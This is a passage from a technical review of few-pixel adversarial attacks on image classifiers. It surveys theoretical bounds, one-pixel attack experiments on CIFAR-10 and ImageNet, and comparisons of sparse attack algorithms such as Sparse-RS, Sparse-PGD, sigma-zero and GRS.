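A large constant $U_c$ can make the guarantee useless. If each of the 3,072 coordinates varies uniformly and independently over only a fraction $a$ of its range, then $U_c = a^{-3072}$.

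| Fraction of the range used | $U_c$ | Changed coordinates for a 99% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 128 |
| 0.99 | about $10^{13}$ | 334 |
| 0.9 | about $10^{141}$ | 1,006 |
| 0.5 | about $10^{925}$ | 2,561 |
| 0.3 | about $10^{1606}$ | no guarantee |

Once the fraction drops below about 0.37, the formula gives a probability below zero even if the attacker can change every coordinate.

Shafahi and colleagues show that if the classifier's region for a class fills less than half the box, and the possible images of that class occupy at least 0.27% of the box, then at least one of those images is within 128 changes of a wrong label. Even 0.27% of the box is an enormous volume for a class of photographs.

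### Uniform binary images

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody study inputs of $n$ bits, with every combination equally likely. They ask how many bit flips it takes to move an input into a classifier's error region, the set of inputs it already gets wrong.

Volume arguments rely on the known result that, among sets of a given volume, Hamming balls are the hardest to reach. A Hamming ball is the set of images that differ from a single image in at most k pixels. Suppose a classifier of 784-pixel black-and-white images has a 1% error rate and makes all its mistakes near the completely black image. Its mistakes are then the images with fewer than about 360 white pixels. A typical image has 392, so turning about 33 of them black causes an error.

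For large $n$, the number of flips that raises the error rate from $\mu$ to $\mu'$ is at most about

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu') - \Phi^{-1}(\mu)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Going from 1% to 50% takes about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ flips, and going from 1% to 99% takes twice as many. Diochnos and colleagues also prove slightly weaker limits that hold for every $n$. For 784 pixels these are about 43 flips to reach 50% and 85 to reach 99%.

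They count an altered input as adversarial only if the classifier's prediction differs from the altered input's own true label. A perfect classifier makes no errors, so it has no adversarial examples under this definition. Shafahi and colleagues instead compare the prediction with the original image's label, so their theorem also applies to perfect classifiers, but some of the altered images it guarantees may belong to another class.

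Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't cover image distributions. It assumes that all inputs are equally likely, and nearly all of those inputs look like static. A classifier's error rate on static can be very different from its error rate on scanned digits.

### Why the guarantee names no target

If the correct region fills at most half the box, the wrong regions together fill at least half. The theorems can use only this combined volume, so they guarantee that the attacker can reach some wrong region, but not one of the attacker's choosing.

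Talagrand's inequality gives a targeted guarantee if the volume of the target label's region is known. For 1,024 colour pixels, a region that fills a tenth of the box is within 85 pixel changes of 99% of random points. The number rises to 169 if the region fills $10^{-10}$ of the box, and to 491 if it fills $10^{-100}$. No change can reach a label that the network never predicts, because its region is empty.

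*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* proves a targeted theorem for L2 changes, assuming that every label keeps at least some fixed share of the box as the images get larger. Under that assumption, the extra change needed to reach a chosen label becomes negligible compared with the untargeted change. The paper calls the assumption reasonable because $m$ regions each fill $1/m$ of the box on average, but individual regions can still be tiny. If a CIFAR-10 network labels almost all static "frog", the regions for the other nine labels together fill only a small part of the box. The untargeted theorem then also fails for photographs of frogs, because the correct region fills more than half the box.

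### Natural images are not spread evenly

The main objection to all these guarantees is that natural images occupy almost none of image space. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* estimates the fraction they occupy by fitting a box around the images of each class in three collections, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 colour pixels, the average class filled about $e^{-0.80n}$ of image space, or roughly $10^{-1067}$. At 96 by 96 pixels, the exponent was $-2.91n$.

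If a class lies inside a box of that volume, its highest density is at least 1 divided by the volume. With the first figure, the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues stays at zero until the attacker can change about 2,750 of the 3,072 coordinates. With the second, it guarantees nothing however many coordinates the attacker can change, since $t^2/n$ cannot exceed $n$.

These volumes are rough estimates. The method needs more images than coordinates, but the seed collection has only 300 originals per class, so the researchers made 100 altered copies of each, using changes such as flipping, cropping and blurring. Even so, the volumes would have to be wrong by hundreds of orders of magnitude for the guarantee to apply.

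A network can be easy to fool even when the guarantee is empty. The same paper attacked networks at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. For the most robust network at each resolution, the mean squared change needed to fool 90% of images fell as resolution increased, by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and more than 20 on AI-generated pictures. Part of that fall occurs because the measure divides by the number of coordinates. On the food photographs, the total L2 length of the change grew by a factor of about 2.6, while the length of the images grew about sixfold. The networks were still easy to fool at every resolution, so their weakness must have a cause that these theorems don't capture.

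### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal and colleagues turn the question around and ask what the data must be like if some classifier does resist sparse changes. They call a class localized if a set of small volume contains most of its probability. Their first theorem supposes that a classifier's error rate stays at or below $\delta$ even when an attacker can change any $t$ coordinates. Then for at least one class there is a set $S$ that contains at least $1-\delta$ of the class's probability and satisfies

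$$\text{vol}(S) \leq \frac{e^{-t^2/n}}{1 - \text{vol}(A)}$$

where $A$ is the classifier's region for that class.

The proof goes as follows:

1. The error rate under attack is an average over the classes, so at least one class has a rate of $\delta$ or less.
2. Let $S$ be the set of points that no change to $t$ coordinates can move out of that class's region $A$. An image from the class lands in $S$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$.
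3. Every point of $S$ is more than $t$ changes away from the rest of the box outside $A$, which has volume $1-\text{vol}(A)$. Talagrand's inequality then limits the volume of $S$.

If all $K$ classes are equally common, each of them must be localized in this way, with $K\delta$ in place of $\delta$.

The theorem is a weak constraint when only a few changes are allowed. With $t = 10$, $n = 3{,}072$ and a region that fills half the box, the upper limit on the volume is 1.94, which exceeds the box's total volume of 1. The limit drops below 1 only when $t$ reaches 47. With $t = 300$ it is about $4 \times 10^{-13}$, still far larger than the volumes estimated for real photographs. The volume limit therefore doesn't rule out a classifier of natural images that resists hundreds of changes.

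Small volume does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists. For example, two classes of random static might differ only in the top left pixel, which is always black in one and always white in the other. Each class lies on a face of the box of possible images, so it has zero volume. A classifier can use this pixel to separate the classes perfectly, but an attacker who can change one pixel can turn any image of one class into an equally likely image of the other, so no classifier does better than guessing under that attack.

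The second theorem therefore adds a separation condition. Suppose each class $j$ has a set $S_j$ that contains at least $1-\delta$ of its probability, and an image from the class lies within $2t$ changes of another class's set with probability at most $\gamma$. Then some classifier has an error rate of at most $\delta + \gamma$ against any $t$ changes.

The classifier gives label $j$ to every point within $t$ changes of $S_j$ and of no other class's set, and labels the remaining points arbitrarily. Suppose an image in $S_j$ is more than $2t$ changes from every other set. After an attacker changes $t$ coordinates, the image is still within $t$ of $S_j$ and more than $t$ from the others, so it keeps its label. The Box-NN classifier was developed from this construction and uses simple boxes in place of the sets.

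Nobody has shown that classes of photographs meet the separation condition. Two photographs usually differ in nearly every pixel, which is encouraging, but the condition applies to sets that contain almost all future photographs of a class as well as those in a training collection. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* describes this as generally intractable to check for real images.

### Are few-pixel adversarial examples inevitable?

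The answer depends on the data. *Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2022) gives an example with a sharp threshold. Each of $d$ coordinates carries a weak signal of the label, $c/\sqrt{d}$ for one label and $-c/\sqrt{d}$ for the other, plus independent random noise. As $d$ grows, an attacker gains nothing against the right classifier if the number of coordinates they can change grows no faster than $d^{0.49}$, but can reduce every classifier to guessing if it grows at least as fast as $d^{0.51}$.

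The classifier that resists the smaller budget scores how strongly each coordinate favours one label over the other. It then discards the highest and lowest scores, as many on each side as the attacker can change, and adds up the rest, so an attacker can't swing the total with a few huge values. An attacker with the larger budget can make the data look the same under both labels by changing roughly $\sqrt{d}$ coordinates, because any one coordinate reveals the label only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the time.

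Some data have no such threshold. *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives one example in which the lowest possible error jumps at a budget of $\sqrt{d}$ and another in which it rises gradually with the budget.

Shafahi and colleagues say that, for natural images, whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed question, because the answer depends on the data, how much the attacker may change and how changes are measured. Pal and colleagues point out that people still recognize photographs with a few altered pixels, which suggests that a robust classifier exists. If so, adversarial examples of that size result from flaws in particular networks rather than from high dimensionality itself.

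An experiment by Shafahi and colleagues supports this view, although it measured L2 changes. They enlarged MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a square block, and proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged relative to the images' L2 norm. But normally trained networks became much easier to fool as the digits grew. After adversarial training, the L2 change needed to fool the networks roughly doubled each time the width of the digits doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier.

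The same enlargement can make a few-pixel attack harder. Suppose each pixel becomes a 3 by 3 block, and a classifier takes the median of each block before classifying the digit. An attacker must change five of the nine copies to alter one original pixel, so the minimum number of changed pixels rises fivefold. Talagrand's bound for evenly spread images of that size rises only threefold.

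## Changing a single pixel

Researchers cannot determine from volume arguments how many photographs can be misclassified after a change to one pixel, so they have to search around actual images. For one-pixel changes, each slice is small enough to examine. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 slices, one per pixel, and each is a cube of that pixel's possible colours.

### A search over five numbers

Five numbers describe a one-pixel change to a colour image: two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. Su and colleagues looked for good combinations with differential evolution, a method that improves a population of guesses by mixing them:

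1. Create 400 random candidates, each a list of five numbers.
2. Give every candidate a "child". To make one, pick three candidates at random, take the first, and add half the difference between the second and the third.
3. Run the network on the images that parent and child produce, and keep whichever gives the target label the higher probability.
4. Repeat for up to 100 rounds, stopping early if the target's probability passes a threshold.

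If the three candidates have column numbers 10, 16 and 12, the child's column is 10 + 0.5 × (16 − 12) = 12. The child's other four numbers are calculated the same way. At first the candidates are spread across the image, so the differences between them are large and the children land far from the first candidate. Once the candidates gather around promising pixels, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer.

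The method needs only the network's output probabilities. This suits one-pixel changes because the gradient poorly predicts the effect of changing a pixel completely.

In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Su and colleagues ran only targeted searches, nine per image, and counted an untargeted success if at least one of the nine worked. Each search ran 100 rounds of 400 candidates, so it tested only about 40,000 of the roughly 17 billion possible one-pixel changes. The success rates are therefore lower limits on the share of images whose classification can be changed by altering one pixel.

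### How often one pixel is enough

In the first version of the study, from October 2017, untargeted attacks on an all-convolutional network succeeded 73.8% of the time with one pixel changed, 82.0% with three and 87.3% with five. The version published in 2019 reports lower success rates for one-pixel attacks, and much lower ones on the standard CIFAR-10 test images.

| One-pixel untargeted success | All-convolutional | Network in Network | VGG16 |
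|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 73.80% | 73.04% | 66.08% |
| Published version, Kaggle images | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% |
| Published version, standard images, nine targeted searches | 22.67% | 32.00% | 30.33% |
| Published version, standard images, one untargeted search | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |

The Kaggle images come from a machine-learning competition that used CIFAR-10. According to *CIFAR 10*, a description of a copy of the competition's dataset, only 10,000 of the 300,000 test images counted towards the score, and the organisers added the other 290,000 to discourage cheating. Su and colleagues noticed that many of the test images were rotated, clipped or blurred, or had a few random bad pixels. They used 500 images per network, and a random draw of that size would contain only about 17 of the scored images.

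They attacked only the standard images that the network classified correctly, but they included misclassified Kaggle images and treated the network's prediction as the correct label. The attack still had to change the prediction for these misclassified images, but many of them probably started close to a decision boundary.

Misclassified images alone are unlikely to explain the gap. The all-convolutional network was 85.6% accurate. If one pixel could change the prediction for all of the 14.4% of images it misclassified, and for 22.6% of the rest, the total would be about 34%, half of the 68.71% reported. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks were more accurate and more confident on the standard images. The researchers had also retrained the networks with small modifications, so the experiment does not isolate one cause.

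The first version describes its images as CIFAR-10 test images, but its success rates are close enough to the Kaggle ones that the images may have come from the same collection. For ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, 23% to 35% is the better estimate. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) still cites the higher figures, with success rates of up to 68% on CIFAR-10.

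The published version also reports 86.53% for three pixels and 86.34% for five on Kaggle images. According to the caption, the two results come from different networks, so the slight drop doesn't show that extra pixels stop helping.

An independent reimplementation by Hyperparticle, in *one-pixel-attack-keras*, gives a wider range of results on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Test accuracy | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
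|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 74.9% | 63% | 34.4% |
| CapsNet | 79.8% | 19% | 0% |
| Purely convolutional network | 88.8% | 13% | 6.7% |
| Network in Network | 90.8% | 34% | 10.0% |
| ResNet | 92.3% | 34% | 14.4% |
| DenseNet | 94.7% | 31% | 4.4% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.3% | 19% | 1.1% |

With 100 images per network, the untargeted rates could easily be off by seven to ten percentage points. The targeted rates are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests ten images with nine targets each, so the zero for CapsNet is weak evidence. Still, the result for Network in Network closely matches the published one. *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2020) reports a larger test on 5,000 images, with rates of 33% for a ResNet and 59% for a LeNet, also close to the figures in the table.

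On ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet, an early convolutional network, using 105 images of 227 by 227 pixels. They searched for changes that lowered the probability of the correct label, counted any wrong label as a success, and succeeded on 16.04% of the images. With so few images, the true success rate could plausibly be between 10% and 24%. They tried only about 25,600 changes per image on average, too few to test even one colour at each of the 51,529 pixels, so the share of images whose label one pixel could change may be considerably higher than the measured rate.

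The successful changes were large, averaging 123 to 145 out of 255 levels per colour value on the Kaggle images, depending on the network, and 158 on ImageNet. The network's confidence in the wrong label is harder to interpret because it depends on when the search stops. It averaged 96% to 98% in the first version, where searches could continue until the target reached 99%, but 51% to 55% on the standard images, where a search stopped as soon as the target overtook the original label. Because those later searches ended just past the boundary, they don't show how far the wrong region extends beyond it.

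### Labels within one pixel of the same photograph

Multiplying the targeted success rate by nine gives the average number of wrong labels per image that changing one pixel could produce. Dividing that number by the untargeted success rate gives the average among images for which the change could produce at least one wrong label.

| Average number of wrong labels reached | All-convolutional | Network in Network | VGG16 |
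|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, all images | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Kaggle, vulnerable images only | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Standard, all images | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Standard, vulnerable images only | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

On the standard images, then, a typical vulnerable photograph is within one pixel of one or two wrong regions. In the first version, Su and colleagues show a rare extreme, a picture of a dog that different one-pixel changes moved to all nine other classes, each with a confidence near 100%. That picture is therefore within one pixel of all nine wrong regions.

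The labels that the attack could produce depended strongly on the image's original class. Changing one pixel often changed a cat image's label to dog but hardly ever to automobile. Su and colleagues conclude that images of the same class share vulnerable directions. The attack usually succeeded about as many times from one class to another as in the reverse direction, as one would expect if the images of both classes lie about equally close to the boundary between them.

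Ships were an exception. One-pixel changes easily made Network in Network misclassify ships but seldom made it classify other images as ships. On the standard images, Su and colleagues found many changes from ship to airplane but few from airplane to ship. Deer were an exception on the all-convolutional network. The exceptions in the first version differed between networks, so they probably reflect each network's decision boundary and not just how similar the photographs are.

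### Can one-pixel changes reveal a region's shape?

Su and colleagues propose that the results for ships depend on the shape of the class's region and how close natural images lie to its boundary. If a class has a wide region, its images can lie far from the boundary, which makes them hard to move out. If the region is mostly long and thin, its images lie close to the boundary, so they are easy to move out, while images from other classes are hard to move in.

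The same pattern would appear if images of one class were simply closer to the boundary, even if neither class's region were thin. Suppose a flat boundary separates ships from airplanes, and one pixel can shift the gap between the two logits by at most 0.5 in either direction. If "ship" leads by 0.3 on a typical ship and "airplane" leads by 1.2 on a typical airplane, one pixel can turn the ship into an airplane but not the reverse.

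More generally, one-pixel changes cannot measure how wide a misclassified region is. For example, an image might have only two grey pixels, A at 0.2 and B at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier might mislabel every image in which A is above 0.7, or only those in which B is also between 0.49 and 0.51. In both cases, brightening A past 0.7 changes the label and changing B alone never does. The one-pixel results are identical, although the first region covers 30% of the space of possible images and the second only 0.6%.

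Distinguishing a wide region from a narrow one requires changing more than one pixel. One could make the successful change and then vary the other pixels slightly. The wrong label would remain in the wide region, but a small change to pixel B would remove it in the narrow one. The curvature measurements by Fawzi and colleagues and by Paiton and colleagues are more consistent with broad regions than with isolated strips, but they cover shorter distances than a full change to one pixel.

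A successful one-pixel change shows that the wrong region contains a point in that pixel's colour cube, at most $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, from the photograph in L2 distance. Because the logits vary continuously, a range of similar colours at that pixel must also change the label. When all 1,024 cubes appear to lie inside the correct region, Su and colleagues call the image robust along those directions. They also found that images could reach more labels when three or five pixels could change, so robustness along every axis does not imply robustness to combinations.

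### How one pixel affects later layers

A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, for each filter. Vargas and Su compared the feature maps of an original image with those of the same image after one pixel had changed. If $F_{i,k}$ is the map for filter $k$ in layer $i$, and $F'_{i,k}$ is the map after the change, their propagation map is

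$$P_i = \max_k \left| F_{i,k} - F'_{i,k} \right|$$

The formula applies separately at each position, so $P_i$ shows where in the layer the change had the greatest effect. A second version averages over filters instead of taking the maximum.

In one successful attack, which made a ResNet classify a CIFAR-10 image as an "automobile", the difference started at a small spot and spread with depth. By the last layer it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map, and some differences were nearly as large as the highest value in the original map. The averaged difference stayed about equally strong throughout, which suggests that the effect was concentrated in a few filters.

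The width of the affected area follows partly from the architecture, although Vargas and Su found the spread surprising. If every filter covers 3 by 3 positions, one pixel can influence 9 positions after one layer, 25 after two and 441 after ten. The strength of the effect is more informative, because later layers could have weakened it.

However, the strength of the effect did not determine whether an attack succeeded. Vargas and Su took some successful changes and applied them to other pixels, where they failed. In one case the effect had almost vanished by the last layer. In another it was as strong as in the successful attack, and the network's confidence fell from 99% to 52%, but the label did not change. In a third the effect was again strong, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. Averaged over many attacks, the effect was also very similar for successes and failures. Evidently,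 a large disturbance in the last layer also has to push the logits in the right direction to change the label.

### Neighbouring pixels

Vargas and Su then tested how much the pixel's position matters. For each successful attack, they made the same change at one of the eight adjacent pixels, and separately at a pixel chosen at random from the whole image.

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks tested | 2,934 | 1,638 |
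| Same change at an adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Same change at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

Changing a pixel adjacent to a successful one worked about seven times as often as changing a random pixel on LeNet, and ten times as often on ResNet. Successful pixels therefore tend to form clusters. This helps differential evolution, because a candidate close to a successful pixel is more likely to succeed than one far away. On ResNet, the effects averaged over many successful attacks were concentrated near the centre of the image.

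The random test also gives a rough count of vulnerable pixels. If a change that works at one pixel of an image on ResNet also works at 3.1% of all pixels on average, it works at about 32 of the image's 1,024 pixels. On LeNet, the count is about 50. The number may vary widely between images. The count leaves out pixels that would work with a different colour, because Vargas and Su did not search for a new colour at each position.

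Su and colleagues report that random one-pixel changes fooled the all-convolutional network on 49.70% of Kaggle images, Network in Network on 41.72% and VGG16 on 15.57%. These rates don't give another clear estimate of how common successful changes are, because the paper describes the test both as 100 random changes per image and as 80,000 evaluations. For a random search to have a 50% chance of success, about 0.7% of all one-pixel changes would have to work if the search made 100 attempts, but only about 0.0009% if it made 80,000.

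Vargas and Su conclude that the vulnerable parts of a network are receptive fields, the patches of the image that units respond to, rather than pixels or individual units. They argue that changing any pixel within a patch affects the same units, and point to the similar rates for adjacent pixels on two very different networks.

The data support the clustering more firmly than they support this explanation. A filter usually has a different weight for each position in its patch, so two adjacent pixels do not have the same effect on a given unit. More exactly, moving the pixel by one place moves its pattern of effects by one place in the first feature maps, and later layers may respond similarly to both patterns. Even so, about two thirds of the adjacent pixels failed, so the exact position matters.

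### Exhaustive search with a known boundary

In *Exploring Adversarial Examples*, Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues (2018) built a task in which the true boundary between classes is known exactly, unlike the boundary between "cat" and "dog" in photographs. They simplified a medical problem, estimating the orientation of a surgical tool, by representing the tool as a straight line through the centre of a black-and-white image. The correct label is 1 if the line's angle is between 0 and 40 degrees, and 0 otherwise.

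They generated every distinct image that this recipe allows at five sizes, from 16 by 16 to 80 by 80 pixels, varying the angle in steps of 0.5, 1 or 2 degrees. The 15 resulting collections ranged from 170 to 10,998 images. They trained five small convolutional networks on each collection, and all 75 networks learned to label every image in their collection correctly. Each training set contained every possible image, so gaps in the training data cannot explain any errors.

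Kügler and colleagues then flipped every pixel of every image, one at a time. The largest collection required about 70 million altered images. Unlike differential evolution, this test finds every one-pixel adversarial example.

Flipping a single pixel made each of the 75 networks misclassify some images. This happened only for lines with angles close to 0 or 40 degrees, where the true label changes.

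Most of the errors near those angles were adversarial examples rather than ambiguous images. Two line images always differ in at least two pixels, so a single flip cannot turn one into another. A flip can produce an image halfway between two lines with different labels, for which no label is clearly right, but only if it affects a pixel along the edges of the lines at 0 and 40 degrees. Flips caused errors most often at pixels some distance from those edges, where they leave the angle of the line just as clear as before.

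These results fit the idea that training determines a network's labels on the data manifold but constrains them poorly just off it. The networks' boundary separated the line images correctly, but a stray pixel, which never occurs in such images, could push an image with a small margin across it. Lines far from the true boundary were safe from one flip, so the results do not show that the boundary passes close to every image.

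A smaller proportion of flips succeeded in larger images, which Kügler and colleagues interpret as greater robustness. But an 80 by 80 image has 25 times as many pixels to flip as a 16 by 16 image. If the proportion fell by less than a factor of 25, the average number of vulnerable pixels per image rose. The experiment also used only small networks with two labels, and the pixels were either black or white, so a flip allowed no choice of colour.

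### Newer networks

Almost all one-pixel measurements come from convolutional networks. Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies published between October 2017 and February 2026. Most tested LeNet, VGG, ResNet, DenseNet or similar networks, and only four used data that the review rates as highly diverse. Much of the newer work speeds up the search for a pixel to change. One attack on three convolutional networks, for example, roughly halved the number of times it had to run the network.

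Vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and let every patch influence every other, are largely missing from this evidence. Morshed and colleagues found almost no standardized measurements for them or for the image encoders of models such as CLIP, which link pictures to text. They warn against concluding that newer networks are more robust or more vulnerable. They searched for the phrases "one-pixel attack" and "single-pixel attack", so they could have missed experiments on transformers in which one pixel was the smallest of several limits on how many pixels could change.

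The clustering that Vargas and Su found might not carry over to transformers. A standard vision transformer divides an image into non-overlapping patches and gives each position in a patch its own weights. Moving a changed pixel by one place can therefore alter its effects, whereas in a convolutional layer it only shifts them. Two adjacent pixels on opposite sides of a patch border also enter the network in separate patches. Repeating the adjacent-pixel test on a transformer, with separate results for pairs inside a patch and pairs across a border, would show whether the clusters depend on convolution.

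## How many pixels suffice, and what training changes

Changing one pixel can fool an ordinary network on roughly a quarter to a third of CIFAR-10 photographs. For the rest, an attacker has to choose several pixels and a colour for each, and there are far too many combinations to try every one. Attacks therefore start from one combination and improve it step by step.

### Proposing a change and accepting it

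*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes these attacks as local searches. The search has a current support of $k$ pixels and a colour for each. A proposal rule generates a slightly different support or different colours, and an acceptance rule determines whether the search adopts them.

Sparse-RS, the random search by Croce and colleagues, starts by giving $k$ random pixels random extreme colours. Each step restores some of these pixels, gives the same number of unaltered ones random extreme colours, and keeps the result only if it brings the image closer to success. An untargeted search measures this by the margin, and a targeted one by the probability of the target label. The number of pixels swapped per step shrinks over time, so the search explores widely at first and then refines what it has found. When allowed to change 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled an ordinary ImageNet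 network on every image, after an average of 171 trials.

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) follows the gradient instead. It keeps a score for every pixel, and the $k$ pixels with the highest scores form the support. Each step uses the gradient to adjust both the scores and the colours, and the search moves to the new point whether or not the change helped. If the support stays the same for three steps, the search draws new scores at random. One version adjusts colours only for pixels in the support, while another adjusts them for all pixels, so that a pixel may already have a useful colour when it enters the support.

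The attack in *σ-zero* (2024) looks for the fewest changed colour values, with no fixed budget. Because the count itself gives no slope to follow, the attack replaces it with a smooth function:

$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

With $\sigma = 0.001$, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, so the total is close to the number of large changes. Gradient descent can lower this total by pushing small changes towards zero. The attack tries to change the label whenever the label is correct, and tries to reduce the number of changes whenever the label is wrong.

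*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces gradient-guided random search (GRS), an attack that uses the gradient to propose swaps but, like Sparse-RS, accepts only those that improve the true result. For each unaltered pixel, GRS calculates a first-order estimate of how far that pixel could lower the margin, then expresses the estimate as a number of standard deviations above average, $z$. It proposes pixels with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$. For adding pixels, $T$ is 4, so a pixel three standard deviations above average is only about twice as likely to be chosen as an average one. For removing pixels, $T$ is 1 because the gradient often predicts the effect of restoring a pixel better than the effect of altering one. At that setting, a pixel three standard deviations above average is about 20 times as likely to be chosen as an average one.

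The signs of the gradient determine the new pixel's colour. GRS also avoids proposing a pixel again until it has accepted a move, because the gradient doesn't change until then and GRS would otherwise keep proposing the same few pixels. Following the gradient's ranking too closely weakens the attack. With $T = 1$ for adding pixels, two ImageNet networks had robust accuracies of 13.0% and 11.0%, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% at $T = 4$.

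### Why the search should accept only improvements

A toy case shows how much the acceptance rule can matter. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of them are helpful, and changing any helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount. The attacker may change 20 pixels and succeeds if at least ten of them are helpful. The attacker can't tell from the gradient which pixels are helpful.

If the search accepts every proposal, each support it tries is no better than a random one. The probability that a random support succeeds is at most

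$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10} \approx \frac{1}{70{,}000{,}000}$$

so the search needs about 70 million steps.

Now suppose the search swaps one random pixel at a time and accepts only improvements. If it already has $j$ helpful pixels, a swap improves the result when it removes one of the $20 - j$ unhelpful pixels and adds one of the $50 - j$ helpful pixels outside the support. The average wait for such a swap is

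$$\frac{20 \times 1004}{(20-j)(50-j)}$$

steps. This is about 20 steps for the first helpful pixel and 45 for the tenth, and the ten waits add up to about 300. The search is so much faster because it never gives up a helpful pixel it has found.

The toy case assumes that effects add up exactly, so some single swap always helps. On a real network, a search that accepts only improvements could get stuck at a support that no single swap improves. The toy case also assumes that the gradient is useless, whereas Sparse-PGD often has a useful one. Still, of the design choices the paper tested, accepting only improvements had by far the largest effect. When GRS accepted every proposal instead, robust accuracy rose from 6.0% to 17.5% on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and from 3.3% to 27.3% on an ordinary ImageNet network.

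### Ordinary networks

The next table gives robust accuracy for two normally trained networks, a version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The last column combines GRS with sparse-AutoAttack, a set of attacks that Zhong and Liu assembled from Sparse-RS and both versions of Sparse-PGD. An image counts as robust in that column only if all the attacks fail on it.

| Images | Pixels changed | Share of all pixels | GRS alone | All attacks combined |
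|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.5% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | 20 | 0.04% | 17.2% | 15.0% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 0.1% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

Changing five pixels is enough to make the network misclassify at least 94% of CIFAR-10 images, including those it already gets wrong. With three pixels, a simpler version of GRS left 21.8% of images correctly classified, so a typical image needs no more than three.

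ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 pictures, but the number of pixels an attacker needs to change grows much more slowly. Robust accuracy falls to 6% at five pixels on CIFAR-10 and at between 20 and 50 pixels on ImageNet. Part of the reason may be that each ImageNet picture has 999 possible wrong labels, many of them close to the right one, such as other breeds of dog. Croce and Hein attacked a network that sorts ImageNet pictures into only nine broad groups, and their CornerSearch attack needed a median of 50 pixels. But CornerSearch is weaker than GRS on large pictures, so the coarser labels may account for only some of the difference.

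All these figures are upper limits on the true robust accuracy. Seven attacks on the same ordinary CIFAR-10 network, each limited to five pixels, show how much a weak attack can overestimate that accuracy.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 61.1% |
| σ-zero | 26.7% |
| PGD₀ | 23.5% |
| Sparse-PGD, adjusting all pixels' colours | 18.6% |
| Sparse-PGD, adjusting only the support | 8.7% |
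| Sparse-RS | 6.8% |
| GRS | 6.0% |

Someone who ran only σ-zero would conclude that more than a quarter of the images withstand any five-pixel change. The comparison is somewhat unfair to σ-zero, which minimises the number of colour values changed rather than the number of pixels. By that measure, changing six values in six pixels is better than changing nine values in three pixels, although only the second fits the five-pixel budget. σ-zero came much closer to GRS on ImageNet, where 5.7% of images withstood σ-zero and 3.3% withstood GRS at 50 pixels on the ordinary network. It matched GRS on two networks trained to resist faint changes.

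GreedyPixel was the weakest attack here. It orders the pixels once, by the gradient at the unaltered image, and never revises that order.

Even GRS missed some adversarial examples. Running its simpler version for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000 lowered the CIFAR-10 figure at five pixels from 5.8% to 5.2%, and combining two shorter runs lowered it to 4.6%.

### Reaching one chosen label

*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tests five attacks in both untargeted and targeted form. The three that reached a chosen label with the fewest changes were σ-zero and PGD₀, which use the gradient, and the paper's own attack, RLGPA, which uses only the predicted label. RLGPA starts from an altered image that already has a label the attacker wants, then restores groups of colour values to their originals, keeping each restoration only if the attack still succeeds. A small network that learns by trial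 and error sets the groups' size and how they are chosen.

Zhou and colleagues report the median change as a share of all colour values. The next table converts these shares to counts for the three attacks, assuming ImageNet images are 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so 11 changed values could belong to anywhere from four to 11 pixels.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, any wrong label | CIFAR-10, chosen label | ImageNet, any wrong label | ImageNet, chosen label |
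|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 4 | 11 | about 15 | about 135 |
| PGD₀ | 21 | 48 | about 75 | about 560 |
| RLGPA | 8 | 26 | about 60 | about 510 |

With these attacks, reaching a chosen label took two to three times as many changes as reaching any wrong label on CIFAR-10, and roughly seven to nine times as many on ImageNet. The ImageNet ratio for σ-zero is particularly uncertain, because rounding could put its untargeted count anywhere from 8 to 22. Zhou and colleagues also had to adapt σ-zero for targeted attacks, and RLGPA had four times as many trials for targeted attacks as for untargeted ones. But SparseEvo, one of the other two attacks, changed slightly fewer values on CIFAR-10 for a chosen label than for any wrong one, though it too had four times as many trials for targeted attacks. Zhou and colleagues used 100 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images for each kind of attack.

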